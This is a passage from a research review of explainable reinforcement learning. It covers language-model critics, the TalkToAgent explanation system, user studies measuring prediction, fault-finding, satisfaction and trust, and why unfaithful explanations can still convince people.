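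Shan and colleagues also found that GPT-5 estimated these chances poorly when it knew too little about the model solving the problem. A value depends on which solver continues the work, and a weak solver may have no hope of finishing a proof that a strong one would complete. An evaluation that ignores the policy may be sensible, but it is not a value in the sense of $Q^\pi$. Their prompt therefore includes the solver's size and its recent success rate.

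### Do the reasons determine the choice?

In Q-learning, the agent compares its Q-values whenever it acts. Most natural-language critics influence actions less directly. In noughts and crosses, a large model reads the evaluations and picks a move, and the policy learns to imitate that choice. Hong and colleagues' agent learns from actions it revised after reading a critique. After training, both policies can act without the critic, so a critique written afterwards plays no part in the decision it appears to explain.

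Even when a model reads the evaluations before choosing, it may not pick the action with the highest score. In a FrozenLake example from the longer paper by Feng and colleagues, each evaluation ends with a score based on the distance to the goal. Moving left scored −0.4, while moving up or right scored −0.5. The model identified left as the highest-scoring move but chose up, with the explanation that this would bring the player closer to the goal. The evaluations also mentioned moving up as a strategy, so the model may have given their wording more weight than their scores. However, its explanation gave the wrong positions for both the player and the goal.

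In another example, the trained Breakthrough model correctly recommended a capture that wins the game, but justified it by referring to "the look-ahead variations", although its standard prompt contains only the board. It presumably picked up the phrase from its training texts, whose writer had such variations to read.

An experimenter can test whether the written reasons affect a decision by editing them. Suppose a model reads evaluations of the road and the bridge and chooses the road. The experimenter could replace "the robot sometimes falls" with "the robot never falls", leave the final score as it is, and see whether the choice changes. Then the experimenter could restore the sentence and change only the score. If the choice changes with the score but not with the sentence, the sentence didn't affect the decision. For a critic like Shan and colleagues', the equivalent test is to edit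 the written reasoning and see whether the score that follows it changes.

Hong and colleagues' comparisons provide indirect evidence on this question. When they used the critiques only to pick the best of several actions, the smaller model's retail score was 0.29 instead of 0.42. The content of the critiques therefore seems to help more than a ranking would, though revising an action can also produce options that sampling would have missed.

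A reason could pass the editing test and still be false. For example, a robot could avoid the bridge because of a sentence about thieves, even if there were none. Checking whether a reason is true requires running the policy and counting how often the predicted events happen, as Lin and colleagues did for their GVFs.

### Language models that describe an ordinary agent

*TalkToAgent* avoids part of this problem because the text has no influence on the agent. The agent is an ordinary numerical controller that regulates the water levels in four connected tanks. Five copies of a language model, usually GPT-4.1, work together to answer a user's question. A coordinator chooses an explanation tool, a coder writes any program the tool needs, an evaluator checks the program, a debugger suggests repairs, and an explainer describes the resulting graphs.

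The tools include Shapley values, rewards split by time and type, and simulations of alternative behaviour. For example, if a user asks about a "more conservative" controller, the system simulates one whose actions move only part of the way towards each new action the agent chose.

On 90 test questions, the coordinator picked the right type of tool 97.5% of the time with GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples in the prompt. With the smallest model and no examples, it was right 85.0% of the time. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled.

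Writing new control policies was harder. The researchers ran each of ten requests seven times and allowed up to ten attempts per request. The debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same kind of error. The evaluator also caught programs that ran but did the wrong thing, such as one that did not keep a pump at full power when the water was low. Since the evaluator is itself a language model, it could have counted a faulty policy as a success.

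These failure counts do not cover the code that splits the reward into parts, and the evaluator's printed instructions mention only policies. The parts must add up to the original reward at every step, and an ordinary program could check this exactly. That check would not catch wrong labels. If the coder swapped the names "damage" and "energy" in the delivery task, the sums would still be right, but the explanation would wrongly give saving energy as the robot's reason for taking the road.

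The final text can be wrong even when the graphs are right, and the researchers judged its quality only by reading examples. One question was what would happen if the controller did the opposite for 200 seconds, to stop the level in the first tank from initially moving the wrong way. According to the paper's main text, this immediately eased the problem in the first tank but made it worse in the second. According to the sample answer in the supplement, however, it amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks. A user who has the graph can check which account matches it.

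## What tests with people have found

Most researchers have not checked whether their explanations make sense to the intended users. Saulières looked at 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, published up to 2024, and found that only 55 (23%) included a user study.

Even a user study may measure only opinions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of confidence or understanding do not show whether an explanation is any use in practice. They want researchers to measure what people can do with it. A claim that an explanation improves understanding can rest on any of four measures:

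- predicting the next action, such as whether the delivery robot will take the road or the bridge
- judging which of two agents is better
- finding a fault, such as the missing records that made a network value B at 8 instead of 6
- rating one's satisfaction with the explanation or one's trust in the agent

A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone who has watched the robot take the road ten times can predict the eleventh trip without knowing that the bridge is dangerous. The study design in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has non-experts identify which features of the surroundings caused an agent to fail, and measures satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately.

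### Predicting the next action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars for each type of reward, and a fourth saw both. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's target before they saw its choice and the explanation, so an explanation could only help them predict later choices.

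No group made the best predictions overall, and none improved during the session. Accuracy varied widely between decision points. At four of them, at least 75% of the group without explanations were right, which left little room for explanations to help. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At one of these, everyone who saw only the reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues think these participants needed the saliency maps to notice how much the agent's own health mattered.

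At three more points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Those given both explanations saw 24 bars, one for each combination of six reward types and four possible targets, as well as the maps, and some participants tried to take all of it into account. One person without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

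The experiment in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* had clearer results. Its 90 participants watched agents in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each person saw one scenario without explanations, one with action influence explanations, which follow a chain of causes to the agent's goal, and one with distal explanations, which also mention a later action that the present one makes possible. They then watched four new videos per scenario and chose between three actions and "I don't know". These are the shares of correct answers:

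| Scenario | No explanation | Action influence | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in every scenario. The advantage of action influence explanations over none was less certain. In the fighting scenario, it had a p-value of 0.019 in one test and 0.056 in another, and in the other two scenarios it was not significant. The test that gave 0.019 treats all 120 answers in a cell of the table as independent, although each person gave four of them. The paper also reports that an earlier study by Madumal and colleagues found action influence explanations better for prediction than explanations based on states and actions alone.

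Distal explanations were significantly better than action influence explanations only in the building scenario. There, their gain over no explanation was 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 46 if the answers were independent. But in that scenario the researchers asked participants what they would do next to support the agent, not what the agent would do. A distal explanation names a later action in the plan, so it may have hinted at how to help.

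In a more recent experiment, reported in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action, received an explanation, and predicted again. The experiment compared explanations that a language model wrote using the paper's method with two simpler kinds and with no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high with the paper's method. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80% of the time at the lower ratio and 95% at the higher one. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 1.5 to 11 for the smallest ratio and 5 to 61 for the largest. The researchers found no significant difference between the method's explanations and those by human experts, although this does not prove that the two are equally good.

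The method treats the agent as a black box, so it does not need the agent's Q-values. People can therefore become much better at predicting what an agent will do without learning anything about the values behind its choices.

Asking people to predict an agent's next action also has practical limits as a test of explanations. Gyevnar and Towers point out that the explanation must not mention the next action, since this would give away the answer, and that single actions reveal little about an agent that takes thousands of them to reach its goal. They suggest also asking people to pick the agent's goal from a list, which requires training several agents with different rewards.

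### Recognising priorities and faults

Septon and colleagues showed participants selected moments from an agent's behaviour. They then asked which of two rewards the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them. In the highway task, for example, participants compared driving fast with staying in the right-hand lane. After exclusions, the highway experiment had 127 participants and the Pacman experiment had 159.

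The researchers selected the moments either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks states where the Q-values of the actions differ most. They also showed some participants reward bars for these moments. The bars improved the answers in both experiments, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.018 for the highway and below 0.001 for Pacman. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS was better than random selection only in Pacman (p = 0.002).

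The hardest questions show how much people still missed:

| Correct answers | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS | Random moments and bars | HIGHLIGHTS and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway agent that slightly prefers speed to changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pacman agent that slightly prefers blue ghosts to normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. In the highway task, the bars raised people's scores above that level. In Pacman, even the best group scored slightly below it, and adding the bars to HIGHLIGHTS barely improved scores.

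Two features of the experiment make the effect of the bars hard to interpret. Participants who saw the bars viewed still images, while the others watched short videos, so the groups differed in more than the explanation. The bars also show how much of each reward the agent expects, which is close to what participants were asked. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. They contrast their results with an earlier study by Huber and colleagues, in which adding saliency maps to summaries of behaviour barely improved people's understanding.

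People can also know an agent's priorities without knowing how good it is. Two highway agents could both prefer speed while one crashes far more often. No one in this study or in the experiments in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* and *Distal Explanations* had to choose the better of two agents, so the results don't show whether reward bars or causal explanations would help with that.

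There is some evidence on finding faults. Anderson and colleagues asked participants at the end of the session to describe how the agent made its decisions, and graded the answers on how many of its basic principles they mentioned. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Based on the published test statistics, this difference accounts for about 12% of the variation in those two groups' scores. Across all participants, seeing reward bars accounts for about 5% of the variation (p = 0.012) and seeing saliency maps for about 2% (p = 0.086).

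Part of this gain may come from the experiment's introduction, which described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. The grading gave credit for writing that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who wrote this had seen the bars.

The introduction cannot explain a subtler observation. The agent had learned to expect large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had randomly attacked friendly units during training with Sarsa. The finished agent seemed to attack its own side only when it had no other option, so the expected penalties were wrong. Someone watching the game would have seen nothing unusual.

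Eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. About half of all participants saw the bars, so this would happen by chance about once in 256 times. But the researchers picked out this result after reading the answers, as one of four categories out of 18 that showed interesting differences, so they were more likely than that to find some such pattern by chance. About seven in eight of the people who saw the bars did not mention the fault.

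The bars did not improve predictions of the agent's next action overall, but they exposed an error in the values. Prediction could hardly have revealed this error, because it rarely affected what the agent did. A developer who tested the bars only on next-action prediction might have discarded them.

### Satisfaction and trust

In Septon and colleagues' experiments, people's ratings did not track the accuracy of their answers. In the highway task, the bars improved people's answers but changed neither their confidence nor their satisfaction. In Pacman, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS, bars or both gave average satisfaction ratings between 5.34 and 5.39, compared with 4.93 for those who saw only random moments. People with the bars gave significantly more correct answers than people with HIGHLIGHTS alone, but the two groups were about equally satisfied.

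The researchers behind *Distal Explanations* came to a different conclusion. They write that their ratings mirror the prediction results, which is true when one compares the two kinds of explanation in the building scenario. It is less true across scenarios. The table shows the share of correct answers next to the share of top ratings (5 out of 5) for how well the explanation helped people understand:

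| Scenario | Distal: correct | Distal: top rating | Action influence: correct | Action influence: top rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 60% | 46% | 53% | 39% |
| Rescue | 80% | 35% | 71% | 37% |
| Building | 81% | 42% | 50% | 19% |

With distal explanations, people were most likely to give a top rating in the fighting scenario, where they gave the fewest correct answers. The scenarios differ in difficulty, so the ratings may partly reflect how familiar a task feels. The researchers say that common sense could have helped people in the fighting and rescue scenarios.

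The evidence for success probabilities consists of ratings. Schroeter and colleagues did not test their method with users, and they note that its effect on trust is unmeasured. They cite a 2022 study by Cruz and colleagues in which non-experts found explanations based on probabilities more useful than those based on technical terms such as Q-values. This is plausible, since "87%" means more to most people than "5.39". But the conversion formula gives 87% for the road, where every delivery succeeds. A person could prefer this explanation and wrongly conclude from it that some deliveries fail, which they would not have concluded from the Q-value.

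Trust is even harder to interpret than satisfaction, because more trust is not always better. The owner of a robot that overestimates the bridge should trust it less after reading a good explanation. If an experiment counted any rise in trust as a success, that explanation would count as a failure. *Distal Explanations* notes that participants in an earlier study of human-robot teams by Wang and colleagues reported their own trust, so it is unclear whether they trusted the robot more because they understood it.

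### Why an unfaithful explanation can convince

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the agent computes. Users normally can't check this because they don't see the computation. They can only compare the explanation with the agent's behaviour and their own idea of a sensible decision, and a false explanation can match both.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner asks why it took the road and is told that the road makes delivery more likely. This is true, and the owner would correctly predict that the robot will take the road again. But the answer leaves out the damage from a fall. If a fall caused no damage, the robot would prefer the bridge.

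The owner would discover the mistake only when the two reasons lead to different actions. Suppose somebody hangs a net under the bridge, so a fall still loses the parcel but no longer damages the robot. The owner would still predict that the robot will take the road, since delivery is still more likely there. But once the robot had learned the new values, it would take the bridge.

Action influence explanations show why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. In the fighting scenario, people who read them still predicted the agent's actions more accurately, by 15 percentage points. This is plausible for a well-trained agent, because its actions are usually good ones. But the explanations don't help someone looking for a fault, who needs to know when the agent acts for a bad reason.

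An engineer can check an explanation against the Q-values without involving users, by testing whether the reward bars add up to the difference between two actions, or whether a decision tree picks the same action as the agent. These checks show whether the explanation describes the agent, but not whether anybody will understand it. The Bellman explanation of the robot's choice matches the Q-values exactly but gives the owner no information about the fall. In Anderson and colleagues' study, the participants who saw both bars and maps were given explanations that the researchers had taken care not to simplify, yet they made the worst predictions at three decision points.

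A user study scores people's answers against an answer key, so what the results mean depends on how the key was made. Septon and colleagues determined each Pacman agent's priorities by watching its actions and its Q-values over several games. But each reward component was trained with its own maximum, so the bars could show rewards that the agent could not collect together. A participant who read the bars correctly could get full marks and still be wrong about what the agent would later do.

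Evidence that an explanation matches the agent and evidence that it helps people can come from different tasks. The decision tree in *Distal Explanations* agreed with the agent 97.4% of the time in the fighting scenario, but the paper reports no such figure for the building scenario, where the explanations helped people most.

One task that Gyevnar and Towers propose would bring the two questions closer together. Participants say what would have to change for the agent to act differently, and the researchers run the agent in the changed situation to check the answers. The owner who had heard only about the chance of delivery would not think of the net. This task has limits too, since an explanation that already names the change gives away the answer, and finding the smallest change that works can take a lot of computation.

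A study could also give one group a plausible but false explanation. If people rated it as highly as a true one, their ratings would not be evidence of faithfulness. The three larger experiments compared explanations with each other or with no explanation, so they cannot show how much of the benefit depended on the explanation being true.
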